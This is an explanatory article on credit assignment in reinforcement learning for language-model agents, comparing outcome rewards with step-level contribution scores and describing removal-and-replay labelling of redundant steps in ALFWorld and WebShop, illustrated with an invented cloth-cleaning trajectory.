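# Scoring an AI agent's intermediate steps by their contribution to completing the task

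## Why outcome rewards credit every step alike

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions brought about the result. It is a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it act and reinforcing what went well. It has become pressing for agents built on language models, which may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. These agents are usually trained with an outcome reward, a single score for the whole attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. A process reward instead scores an individual step. A contribution score is a process reward that tries to measure how much a step advanced the eventual solution. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 methods of credit assignment for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of which deal wholly or partly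 with agents.

### The agent loop

An agent here is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, which may be a web browser, a phone or a simulated house. The model receives the task and a description of the current situation (the observation), usually writes a little reasoning, and outputs an action. Software carries out the action and returns a new observation of the changed situation. An action and the observation it produces make up a step. The full record of an attempt is a trajectory, and the last action of a successful trajectory, which completes the task or submits the answer, is the final solving action. The model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Since the policy picks actions at random according to these probabilities, two attempts at the same task can go quite differently.

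Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) print one such run in full in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*. The task was to clean a cloth and put it on the countertop in a bathroom that also had six drawers, a sink and a toilet. At each step the model received the task, up to two of its most recent steps, the current observation, what it was holding, and the available actions. It completed the task in six actions, none of them wasted. It went to the countertop, took the cloth, went to the sink, washed the cloth, returned to the countertop and put the cloth down.

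That run comes from ALFWorld, which with WebShop supplies most of the evidence on contribution scores. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores into a text game. The agent types commands to find an object, sometimes clean, heat or cool it, and put it in its place. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a written request, searches the catalogue, picks options such as size and colour, and buys something.

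Both are short by current standards. Zhang puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

### Training on the outcome alone

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes how reinforcement learning improves a policy over repeated rounds. The trainer draws a batch of tasks, has the current policy attempt each one several times, and scores every finished attempt. It converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than some baseline. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can move them. The adjusted policy produces the next round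 of attempts.

A good deal depends on where the baseline comes from. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict from any point in an attempt how much reward was still to come. A good critic could in principle tell one step from another, since its forecast would rise after a useful action and fall after a bad one. But a critic is usually about as large as the policy itself, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token when the only score arrives with the last one. Both complaints appear in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. GRPO drops the critic and takes the average reward of several attempts at the same task as the baseline:

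advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each failure gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1.

GRPO then gives that one number to every token of the attempt. In *DeepSeekMath*, an attempt was a single written answer to a mathematics problem. Cheng and colleagues describe applying the method to agents by treating a whole trajectory as the answer, so all its steps share one advantage.

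The trajectory below shows this effect on a small invented task, "put a clean cloth on the shelf". It is one of the two successes in the group of four.

| Step | Action | Observation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open drawer A | The drawer is empty | +1 |
| 2 | Open drawer B | There is a cloth inside | +1 |
| 3 | Take the cloth | The agent holds a dirty cloth | +1 |
| 4 | Look at the shelf | The shelf is bare | +1 |
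| 5 | Wash the cloth | The cloth is clean | +1 |
| 6 | Put the cloth on the shelf (final solving action) | The task is complete | +1 |

Without step 5, the agent would have put a dirty cloth on the shelf. Step 4 produced nothing the agent later used, and step 1 revealed an empty drawer. All three steps receive +1, so the update makes the policy more likely to repeat each of them.

The advantages are ±1 only when half the attempts succeed. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125, and the success gets about +2.65 while each failure gets about −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases, in which the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This is awkward for an agent because the rarer success is, the more strongly training reinforces every step of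 the one successful attempt, including steps that contributed nothing.

If all attempts in a group get the same score, as when all succeed or all fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Verma treats this mainly as a reason why learning stalls, but it also means that useless steps can remain. Once the policy reliably gets the cloth onto the shelf, all four attempts earn 1, whether or not they opened drawer A or stopped to look at the shelf on the way, so an outcome reward no longer trains the policy to drop those steps.

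### The two errors to correct

This kind of training works even though it is coarse. Cheng and colleagues list figures showing that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, completes about 4% of ALFWorld tasks when it is only prompted. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model reaches 72.8% on ALFWorld and 56.8% on WebShop after GRPO training with outcome rewards alone.

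It works because the policy makes many attempts, and useful steps tend to turn up more often in the successes. To see both the strength and the weakness of this, take the other three (equally invented) attempts at the cloth task:

- The second attempt, a success, opens drawer B straight away, takes the cloth, washes it and puts it on the shelf.
- The third, a failure, opens drawer B, takes the cloth and puts it on the shelf unwashed.
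- The fourth, also a failure, opens drawer B, takes the cloth, looks at the shelf, washes the cloth and puts it back in the drawer.

Looking at the shelf happened once in a success and once in a failure, so its advantages add up to zero, which is about right. Washing the cloth happened in two successes and one failure, so its total is +1. Opening drawer A happened only in the first attempt, and its total is also +1. (These sums ignore the division by attempt length in GRPO's original formula.) Over thousands of attempts at this task, opening drawer A would also happen in failures, and its total would fall toward zero. But real groups are small. Cheng and colleagues used eight attempts per task, and the longer a trajectory is, the more idle steps get credit by chance. Zhang concludes that equal credit is a crude approximation that works on shorter trajectories but becomes less informative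 as they lengthen.

*AdaStep* (2026) reports the same accident in a real ALFWorld run. The agent needed to cool a pot. In four attempts it washed the pot at some point instead, which does nothing to cool it, and one of those attempts still succeeded. The trainer was GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation. Even so, washing the pot got an advantage of +4.13 in the success and −0.74 in each of the three failures, a total of about +1.9 in favour of a pointless action.

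A contribution score should first stop rewarding useless steps in successful attempts. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrajEvolve* that rewarding only the final result encourages such steps, because training reinforces every step in a successful attempt.

A simple remedy is to subtract a small penalty for every step. At 0.05 a step, the six-step cloth trajectory would earn 0.7 instead of 1, and the four-step one would earn 0.8. This favours short attempts over long ones, but the six steps still share a single reward, so washing the cloth gets no more credit than looking at the shelf. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses a reward like this as its outcome-only baseline, taking the value of the final clinical decision and subtracting a penalty for each question the model asked. This reward doesn't distinguish a question that changed the decision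 from an irrelevant one, and a policy can do well on average by committing to a decision after a single question. Wen and colleagues also worry that a blanket penalty on length discourages attempts that are long because the task needed it.

A more detailed score for the whole trajectory still credits every step alike. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for agents that operate phones. Half of the reward depends on the share of necessary sub-goals the agent reached, and half on the ratio of necessary sub-goals to steps taken. The report found that one number per trajectory could not identify which step caused a failure, and it added a separate rating for every action.

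The second job concerns failed attempts, where outcome rewards penalize correct steps. In the fourth cloth attempt, the agent found the cloth, took it and washed it, as the task required, but each of those steps gets −1 because the attempt later failed. In a long trajectory, this can affect many steps. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, and the dozens of correct actions that follow receive the same penalty as the mistake.

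Some evidence from mathematical reasoning, though not from agents, suggests that failed attempts can contain many sound steps. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, used a stronger model to find the first mistake in each of a set of wrong solutions. More than 60% of those mistakes came after the 50th step, so a typical failure began with a long run of sound reasoning, all of which an outcome reward would penalise. On their hardest problems, more than 80% of the groups had no successful attempt at the start of training. Every advantage in those groups was therefore zero, and the sound steps earned neither credit nor penalty. A score that credited useful steps within failed attempts could provide a training signal from those groups too.

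Cheng and colleagues measured both errors directly in agents early in training on ALFWorld, with eight attempts per task and a limit of 50 steps. About 65.3% of the steps in successful trajectories did not advance the task, while about 22.0% of the steps in failed trajectories did. At the 65.3% rate, a successful trajectory of 20 steps contains about 13 that do not advance the task, and all 13 get the same positive advantage as the 7 that do. The cloth example has a smaller share of doubtful steps, two out of six. The study also proposes a scoring method, GraphGPO, which credits a step for bringing the agent nearer to the goal on a map built from all the attempts.

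These figures come from one environment and a policy that had barely begun to learn. A trained policy presumably wanders less, so 65.3% is probably near the high end. It also matters what counts as "did not advance the task". ALFWorld agents often have to search drawers and cabinets for an object. Opening an empty drawer brings an agent no closer to finishing, but it has to open some drawers because it can't see inside them. Whether step 1 of the cloth example deserves no credit, or some credit for ruling out drawer A, depends on which of several competing meanings of "contribution" one adopts.

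## What it can mean for a step to contribute

Researchers who score an agent's steps use the word "contribution" in at least five senses. A step may contribute because the solution fails without it, because it did better than the agent's other options, or because it raised the chance of success. It may also contribute because later steps or the final solving action use its result, or because an informed judge says it helped. The five senses give the same result for washing the cloth but different results for opening drawer A, and some give the final solving action surprisingly little credit.

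To score the cloth trajectory, suppose that before step 1 the current policy has a 0.40 chance of completing the task, and that this chance is 0.45, 0.70, 0.80, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00 after steps 1 to 6 respectively. A few more invented figures allow steps to be compared with alternatives. If the agent opens drawer B first, its chance is 0.70. If it puts the dirty cloth on the shelf, it notices the mistake half the time, so its chance is 0.50. If it puts the clean cloth back in the drawer, it never recovers, so its chance is 0. Looking at the shelf does not change the chance.

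| Step | Does the solution fail without it? | Score against an alternative | Change in chance of success | Did later steps use its result? | Would a judge say it helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open drawer A (empty) | No | −0.25 (open drawer B) | +0.05 | Not directly | Probably, as part of a search |
| 2. Open drawer B | Yes | +0.25 (look at the shelf) | +0.25 | Yes, in step 3 | Yes |
| 3. Take the cloth | Yes | +0.10 (look at the shelf) | +0.10 | Yes, in steps 5 and 6 | Yes |
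| 4. Look at the shelf | No | −0.15 (wash the cloth) | 0 | No | Probably not |
| 5. Wash the cloth | Yes | +0.45 (put it on the shelf dirty) | +0.15 | Yes, in step 6 | Yes |
| 6. Put the cloth on the shelf | Yes | +1.00 (put it back in the drawer) | +0.05 | It completes the task | Yes |

### Steps the solution cannot do without

The removal test deletes a step from a successful trajectory, runs the remaining actions again and checks whether the task still succeeds. Wen and colleagues use it to label steps as necessary or redundant. The test suits anyone who wants shorter trajectories, and the environment supplies the answer. But the answer is only yes or no, so steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 all get the same score. The test also can't be used on a failed attempt, because it checks whether removing a step turns success into failure.

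A failure after removing a step does not prove that the task required that step, either. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the attempt fail because the agent is still in the bathroom, even though the whole detour was unnecessary. Removing one step at a time can also make necessary work look unnecessary. If an agent washes the cloth twice, the attempt still succeeds if one washing is removed, but fails if both are.

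The removal test can't judge steps that only gather information. The rerun repeats actions that the agent originally chose using that information, so deleting the step that supplied it doesn't affect the result. Wen and colleagues accept this limit and label all such steps necessary by default. In the cloth example, looking at the shelf would count as necessary because it changes nothing in the house, even though it served no purpose. Opening drawer A was part of the search, but it does change something in the house, so it would presumably go through the removal test and come out redundant.

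One way round this is to delete the information and let the agent choose again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for search agents. It removes one of the ten documents a search returned, keeps everything before that point, and lets the agent continue. Whatever the agent then does differently is the effect of the missing document. The study found that static measures of a document's usefulness do not predict this effect.

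### Steps whose results the agent used

It takes less work to look at what happened to a step's result afterward. *CodeTracer* (2026), which labels faulty steps in the runs of agents working at a command line, has a category for "unuseful" steps, which are redundant or produce something the agent never uses later. *ASCon* (2026), a method for tracing failures in teams of agents, uses a language model to link two steps if the later one reuses the earlier one's content, works within a goal or constraint set by the earlier one, or responds to it. *CausalFlow* (2026) gets such links from the software that runs the agent, which can record, for instance, that a tool's response depends on the call that produced it.

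This needs only one recorded trajectory, successful or not, and gives a readable account of how the agent reached the solution. The agent opened the drawer that held the cloth in step 2, took the cloth in step 3, washed it in step 5 and put it down in step 6.

The weakness is that a step can affect later actions without its output being used, or have its output used without affecting them. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A text search that finds nothing passes no content to later steps, but it may lead the agent to leave the right directory. Reading a long file may add thousands of tokens to the agent's context without changing any later action. Opening drawer A resembles the empty search. Whether a scorer links it to step 2 may depend on whether the agent happened to write "drawer A is empty, so I will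 try drawer B" in its reasoning.

### Steps that raised the chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued that a process reward should measure progress, the change in the likelihood of a correct answer from before a step to after it. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents in *AgentPRM* and distinguished progress from promise, the chance of success once the agent has taken an action. In the cloth trajectory, step 4 (looking at the shelf) has a promise of 0.80 but a progress of 0, because earlier steps had already raised the chance of success to 0.80.

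Measuring progress by the chance of completing the task also works when an agent has to take a detour. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that must leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there. Leaving would lower a score based on closeness to the page, but it raises the chance of posting the comment.

He and colleagues prove that these changes add up to the outcome minus the chance at the start. In the cloth trajectory, 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.60, which is 1 − 0.40. The same holds for failures. In the fourth attempt from the earlier group, with the same invented chances, opening drawer B scores +0.30, taking the cloth +0.10, looking at the shelf 0, washing the cloth +0.15 and putting it back in the drawer −0.95, a total of −0.40. Only the mistake gets a negative score, whereas an outcome reward could not separate it from the sound steps.

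Opening drawer A gains 0.05, although the solution works without it, because the agent then has one fewer place to search. The final solving action also gains only 0.05, although the task can't be completed without it, because by that point the policy already puts the cloth on the shelf 95% of the time. For the same reason, if the policy always washed dirty cloths, its chance of success before step 5 would already be 0.95 and washing would score 0. A low score can therefore mean either that a step is useless or that the policy takes it reliably, so deleting low-scoring steps will sometimes remove essential ones.

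### Steps that did better than an alternative

Training makes some actions more likely at the expense of others, so the most direct question for it is how an action compares with what else the agent could have done. Zhang's survey of credit assignment gives this a general form:

contribution = expected reward with the actual action − expected reward with a reference action

Both expectations start from the same state, with everything that could affect the outcome restored. Both also follow the same continuation rules, which cover the policy that finishes the task, how long it may run, how its result is checked and how randomness is handled. Restarting the whole task with one action changed would be a different comparison, because it discards the history that led to the decision.

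The formula has no value until someone picks the reference action. Suppose the agent is holding a dirty cloth at step 5. Washing it scores 0.95 − 0.50 = +0.45 against putting it on the shelf dirty. Now suppose the policy washes the cloth two times in three and puts it down dirty otherwise. Its average chance of success is ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.50 = 0.80, so washing scores +0.15 against that average. This equals the change in the chance of success in the table, because that change uses the policy's own usual behaviour as the reference. As He and colleagues point out, the change therefore does not measure how close a step came to the best available action.

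*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026), a study of ALFWorld, instead compares the agent's action with the average of four sampled alternatives, each completed by the same fixed policy. The study also reruns the agent's own action, because a single success or failure in the original attempt is weak evidence of how often that action leads to success.

The score also depends on what information the reference assumes. Opening drawer A scores −0.25 against opening drawer B only because the cloth was in drawer B. For an agent with no information about where the cloth was, the expected result is the same for either drawer, so the difference is about 0.

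He and colleagues split each change in the chance of success into the effect of the action, compared with what the policy would usually do, and the luck in what the agent then observed. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that drawer A held the cloth, and that the chance of success would be 0.70 if the cloth was there and 0.45 if it wasn't. Before the drawer opened, the expected chance of success was 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50. Deciding to open it therefore added 0.10 to the starting 0.40, and finding it empty subtracted 0.05. If the estimate comes from restoring one particular house, though, drawer A is empty every time, so there is no luck to separate out and the whole change is credited to the action.

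The continuation policy matters as much as the reference. Setlur and colleagues consider a policy that makes K tries from the same point and succeeds if any of them does. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this formula to calculate the stronger policy's success probability from the current policy's, without a second model.

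With four tries, the chance of completing the cloth task, measured before step 1, rises from 0.40 to about 0.87. Washing the cloth now adds less than 0.002 instead of 0.15, because the agent would almost certainly wash it in at least one of four tries from step 4. Opening drawer A still adds about 0.04, so it now contributes more than washing the cloth, even though the recorded trajectory is the same.

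Nearly every step scores 0 if the continuation policy is strong enough to succeed from anywhere or too weak to succeed from anywhere. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments on mathematics with a small model, a continuation policy given four tries worked better than one given two or 32.

A step's measured contribution can also depend on the budget allowed for finishing the task. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looked for the step at which coding agents failed their tasks. It first gave each continuation only the budget the agent had left at that point, then repeated the search on ten trajectories with the full budget. The two searches agreed to within three steps in only six of the ten. Where they differed, the full-budget search placed the failure later, so part of the damage attributed to earlier steps came from the agent running out of budget.

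### Helpful steps and correct steps

Asking a judge avoids all these reruns, and a judge can consider things that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether a search was sensible. The score's meaning then depends on how the question is worded. Liu and colleagues showed judges whole ALFWorld trajectories and found that asking whether an action helped distinguished useful actions from the rest much better than asking whether the task would succeed. Judges asked about success gave similar scores to every action, since all the actions in a trajectory share one outcome.

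A judge may also blame a different step from the one where the chance of success fell. In 47 coding trajectories examined in *Executable Prefix Values*, edits made up 6% of the decisive steps but 31% of the steps that judges blamed. Reads made up 81% of the decisive steps. An agent often draws a wrong conclusion from something it reads some time before it writes that conclusion into the code. The edit is visibly incorrect, but much of the fall in the chance of success came earlier, at the read.

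Correctness and contribution need separate scores. Some correct steps are useless, such as looking at the shelf or restating a mathematics problem before solving it. A mistaken step can also help. For example, a policy that seldom chooses to wash things might put the dirty cloth on the shelf, see that the task is still incomplete, inspect the cloth and find the dirt. Putting the cloth down was wrong, but it may have raised the chance of success by revealing what the task needed. Setlur and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning, where a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before reaching the answer.

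For agents, correctness is often hard to define. Xi and colleagues give the example of clicking the wrong button on a website and then pressing "back". The click was a poor choice, but it wasted only one step and did no lasting harm.

Some labelling schemes separate a step's correctness from its usefulness better than others. *CodeTracer* has separate labels for incorrect and unuseful steps. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), a system for operating phones, labels each step as reasonable or unreasonable and separately marks its impact as positive, negative or neutral, so an unreasonable step can have a positive impact. But its judge is instructed to label incorrect, redundant and counterproductive steps all as "unreasonable", and the system keeps only reasonable steps for training, which excludes mistakes that happened to help.

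*TRIAGE* (2026) sorts steps into decisive progress, useful exploration, no progress and regression. It treats exploration as a separate type of progress because exploring improves what the agent knows without completing any part of the task. Opening a container is one of its examples, so step 1 of the cloth trajectory would count as useful exploration. Step 4 is harder to classify, because it revealed that the shelf was bare but didn't affect what the agent did next. A second look at the shelf would count as regression, since *TRIAGE* puts repetition that yields no new information in the same category as actual damage.

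None of this shows which score trains an agent best. Haiyue Zhang treats four things as separate targets that each need their own test: whether a step is correct, how it ranks among other steps, how useful it is as a place to restart a failed attempt, and how useful it is in training.

### What logs alone cannot settle

Zhang's survey proves two results about when an evaluator can measure the contrast. In the first, the evaluator restores the state before the step, runs the actual action and the reference action from that state, and finishes both runs under the same rules. If both actions are possible there and mean the same thing in each run, the average difference in reward over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the contribution. The restored state must include the environment and anything hidden in it. If a file or web page has changed in the meantime, giving the model the same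 text again is not enough.

The second result concerns people who have only logs, meaning the text the agent saw, the action it took and the reward it got. Suppose a hidden fair coin lands on 1 or 0, and the agent's action always matches it. The observed reward is always 1. The log therefore shows action 1 about half the time and action 0 the other half, and success every time. It never shows what the other action would have earned on the same toss, and those missing rewards decide the answer. Here are two ways to fill them in:

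| World | Coin | Action taken | Reward with action 1 | Reward with action 0 | Effect of choosing action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 (observed) | 0 | +1 |
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (observed) | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 (observed) | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (observed) | −1 |

In the first world, action 1 always works and action 0 works only when the coin shows 0. The average effect of choosing action 1 is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = +½. In the second world, action 0 always works and action 1 works only when the coin shows 1, so the average effect is (0 − 1) ÷ 2 = −½. Both worlds produce the same log, so no method that uses only the log can determine whether action 1 helps or hurts, however much data the log contains.

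The proof assumes that the action depends on something missing from the log, which need not be true for a language-model agent. He and colleagues argue that if the log contains the policy's entire input, then for a given input the choice of action varies only through random sampling, which is unrelated to hidden facts about the task. Attempts with identical histories then form a natural experiment, and their results can be compared fairly, provided the policy sometimes takes each action.

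Both conditions can fail. Many agents shorten their own history to save space. If a choice depended on a detail that is no longer in the log, that detail has the same effect as the hidden coin. The second condition fails when a policy always does the same thing at a given point, because there are no other choices to compare. He and colleagues resampled the agent's choice at ten points in three coding runs, and at five of those points the agent made the same kind of choice every time.

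This is why some researchers now want claims about what a step did to be based on more than a log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a reporting standard: anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should freeze the state, remove or replace that thing, and run the agent from there. An estimate that requires fewer resources would be acceptable if its makers had first checked it against a representative set of cases tested this way.

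## Finding redundant steps by removing them and replaying

The removal test deletes a step and replays the rest. It needs no model calls, only an environment that can restart a task and repeat a recorded list of actions. Wen and colleagues built their training method, TrajEvolve, around this test, and it does not use graded scores. They argue that training mainly requires knowing whether a step helped, which an environment can check, while the true amount of credit is practically impossible to obtain.

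### How the algorithm labels a trajectory

Deleting one action often makes later ones impossible. For example, an agent can't wash a cloth it never took. The algorithm therefore removes a step together with these dependent steps. They are easy to spot in ALFWorld because it returns "Nothing happens." after an impossible command.

The algorithm goes through a successful trajectory from the first step to the last and keeps a list of the steps it has found redundant so far. At each step it does the following:

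1. If the step is already on the list, label it redundant and move on.
2. Otherwise, replay the trajectory without this step and without anything on the list, skipping any later action that has become impossible.
3. If the task still succeeds, label the step redundant and add it to the list, along with the actions that became impossible.
4. If the task fails, label the step necessary and keep it in later replays.

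On the cloth trajectory, this gives:

| Step | Steps deleted | Later actions that become impossible | Result of the replay | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open drawer A | 1 | None | Success | Redundant |
| 2. Open drawer B | 1, 2 | 3, 5, 6 | Failure | Necessary |
| 3. Take the cloth | 1, 3 | 5, 6 | Failure | Necessary |
| 4. Look at the shelf | Not tested | | | Necessary by default |
| 5. Wash the cloth | 1, 5 | None | Failure (the cloth is dirty) | Necessary |
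| 6. Put the cloth on the shelf | 1, 6 | None | Failure | Necessary |

The replay has to run to the end to show that step 5 is necessary. Without the washing, the agent can still take every later action, and only the final check of the house reveals that the cloth on the shelf is dirty.

Wen and colleagues give a real ALFWorld example in which the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It first went to two drawers and opened them, finding nothing in one and a spoon in the other. Removing "go to drawer 1" made "open drawer 1" impossible, but the task still succeeded, so the method labelled both steps redundant after a single replay. It labelled the two steps for the second drawer redundant in the same way. It labelled the other six steps necessary, from walking to the countertop where the knife lay to putting it on the side table.

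Removals accumulate because of cases like the cloth washed twice, where either washing can be removed, but not both. Once the first washing is removed, the replay that tests the second contains no washing and fails, so the second stays. The remaining steps are therefore always enough to complete the task.

The algorithm keeps the wrong washing, though. It labels the first "redundant" and the second "necessary", even though the first cleaned the cloth and the second did nothing. Testing steps from last to first would fix this case but mislabel a step in the cabinet example, where the agent makes a pointless detour to the bathroom. The forward pass tests the trip to the bathroom before the return. Without that trip, the agent never leaves the cabinet and the task still succeeds, so the return then turns out to be redundant too. A backward pass would test the return first and label it necessary,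 because removing only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom.

### What a single pass misses

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for sequences of actions, faced these problems decades ago. *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans* (Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani, 2014) describes an algorithm called Action Elimination, which Fink and Yang introduced under another name in 1992 and Nakhost and Müller published in 2010. The algorithm deletes an action and whatever depends on it, checks whether the plan still reaches the goal, and keeps the deletion if it does. TrajEvolve's labelling follows the same procedure, but does the check in a live environment instead of using a formal description of the actions.

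Balyo and colleagues use a circular route to show how much the order of deletion matters. Five points on a circle are numbered 1 to 5, and an agent has to get from point 1 to its neighbour, point 5. It moves straight to 5, moves back to 1, and then goes the long way round through 2, 3 and 4. Action Elimination tests the first move by removing it. The move back becomes impossible, but the agent still reaches point 5 by the long route, so Action Elimination deletes both moves. Four moves remain, although the original plan contained a one-move solution. The method therefore labels the direct move redundant and all four moves of the long route necessary. An agent's task might end when it first reaches point 5, but the result is the same if the agent still has to do something there, such as press a button.

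Balyo and colleagues propose a version that works out every possible deletion before making the most valuable one. On the circle, removing the move back also makes the whole long route impossible, so this version deletes those five moves and keeps the direct one. However, its running time for a plan of n actions can grow with n³ instead of n².

Neither version finds every redundant step. Suppose a task requires a lamp to be on, the lamp is on from the start, and the agent presses its switch twice. Removing either press leaves the lamp off, so each press appears necessary, although the two together achieve nothing. To catch such cases, an algorithm has to try removing combinations of steps, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra step. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp note in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* that reducing a plan to its lowest-cost version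 without redundant actions is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

The "redundant" label therefore deserves more trust than the "necessary" label, because it is backed by a replay in which the task succeeded without the step. "Necessary" means only that one particular removal failed. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing the cabinet example, but their algorithm still labels every step that fails the test as necessary.

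### Steps that only gather information

Replay can't test a step that only gathers information, so step 4 got its label by default. Wen and colleagues report that the vast majority of steps in ALFWorld and WebShop change the environment, so the default label rarely matters there. They also tried ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where agents spend many steps looking at objects, reading instructions and taking temperatures. For that environment, they sorted actions by verb, kept all the information-gathering ones and tested the rest.

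The trained agent completed 95.3% of ScienceWorld tasks of the kinds it had trained on, compared with 92.2% for GRPO and 93.0% for GiGPO. On new variants of those tasks, it completed 89.1%, compared with 86.7% and 87.5%. These gains are smaller than those on ALFWorld, as one would expect if the test misses many useless steps, although the other methods' high scores also left less room for improvement.

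*AGORA* (2026), a method for shortening agents' histories, applies a smaller version of the test that *Bridge Evidence* used on documents. It removes an earlier step from the history and checks whether the agent's next action changes. In one example, an agent is about to put a metal block in a cold bath. Without the record of picking up the block, it looks at the block instead. Without the record of looking at a thermometer, it still puts the block in the bath, so *AGORA* classifies the thermometer step as non-critical.

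Looking at the shelf would probably fail this test too, since an agent holding a dirty cloth has reason to wash it either way. Opening drawer A might pass, because an agent with no record of having opened it might open it again before trying drawer B. Remembering a failed search can therefore save a step. But a changed action isn't always a better one, and the test covers only one decision at a time.

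Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, removed many steps at once and let the agent finish the task. They took 100 attempts at difficult exam questions by a search agent and deleted each final answer. A separate model had already divided the earlier steps into those that carried evidence for the answer and those that didn't. The agent then continued from one of three histories:

| History the agent kept | Correct answers | Average total turns |
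|---|---|---|
| All steps | 35% | 11.09 |
| Only the steps with evidence | 33% | 8.14 |
| Only the other steps | 27% | 11.67 |

The gap between the last two rows is small, at six questions in a hundred. The number of turns supports the same conclusion, though, since an agent without the evidence had to find it again. The experiment supports the division of steps as a whole but can't show that any single step is classified correctly.

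### What training on the labels achieved

Replay can't label steps in failed trajectories, so Wen and colleagues train a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that reads a trajectory and predicts whether a given step is necessary. Before the main training begins, the classifier learns from replay labels on about 2,000 successful trajectories produced by a larger model. These trajectories don't have to be efficient, because wasteful ones supply more examples of redundant steps.

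Over the first 50 rounds of training, the classifier agreed with the replay labels on 95.1% of steps in successful ALFWorld trajectories and 87.6% in successful WebShop ones. Failed trajectories have no replay labels, so Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Agreement was lower, at 85.0% for ALFWorld and 77.3% for WebShop, though some of the disagreements may be the judge's errors. The method depends on the classifier for these failed trajectories, where it is less reliable and harder to check.

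During training, a successful attempt loses reward in proportion to its share of steps labeled redundant, and each step labeled necessary gets a small bonus. In a failed attempt, the bonus goes to the steps before the first one that is invalid or that the classifier labels redundant.

TrajEvolve also repairs old trajectories and trains on them, a process Wen and colleagues call trajectory evolution. Every five rounds, it picks two trajectories per task, preferring long ones with many invalid actions. It deletes the redundant steps from successful trajectories. In failed ones, it either replaces a badly formatted action with the nearest valid one or goes back to just before a mistake and lets the policy continue from there. It then runs the repaired trajectories in the environment and trains only on those that succeed.

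The table gives success rates for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, averaged over three training runs:

| Benchmark and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | TrajEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 78.1% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 87.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 58.3% | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 65.9% | 68.8% | 82.0% |

Successful trajectories also became shorter, averaging 7.91 steps on ALFWorld and 5.15 on WebShop, compared with 11.26 and 12.61 for GRPO. Most of this shortening doesn't require a removal test, because GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same situation and deletes nothing, averaged 8.76 and 5.33. The averages also cover different sets of tasks, since each includes only the tasks that method completed.

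It is harder to tell how much of the improvement in success comes from the step labels. When Wen and colleagues removed one component at a time, performance fell more without the repairs than without the step-level credit on both benchmarks. Since the repairs use the labels to decide what to delete, this suggests that the labels help more by producing better examples than by distributing credit within the examples the policy already has.

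Wen and colleagues give a possible mathematical reason for this. If a policy takes a redundant action with probability p at each of n points where one is possible, an attempt is clean, meaning it has no redundant steps, with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2 and n = 20, that is about 1.2%, and a group of eight attempts contains a clean one only about 9% of the time. They assume that the policy learns to take fewer redundant steps only when a group contains both clean attempts and attempts with redundant steps. Under this assumption, the time needed to reduce redundancy grows exponentially with the length of the task, unless a trainer adds clean trajectories by hand. The assumption is strong, because TrajEvolve's own reward already ranks an attempt with one redundant step above an attempt of the same length with five, so a policy could improve even if none of its attempts were clean.

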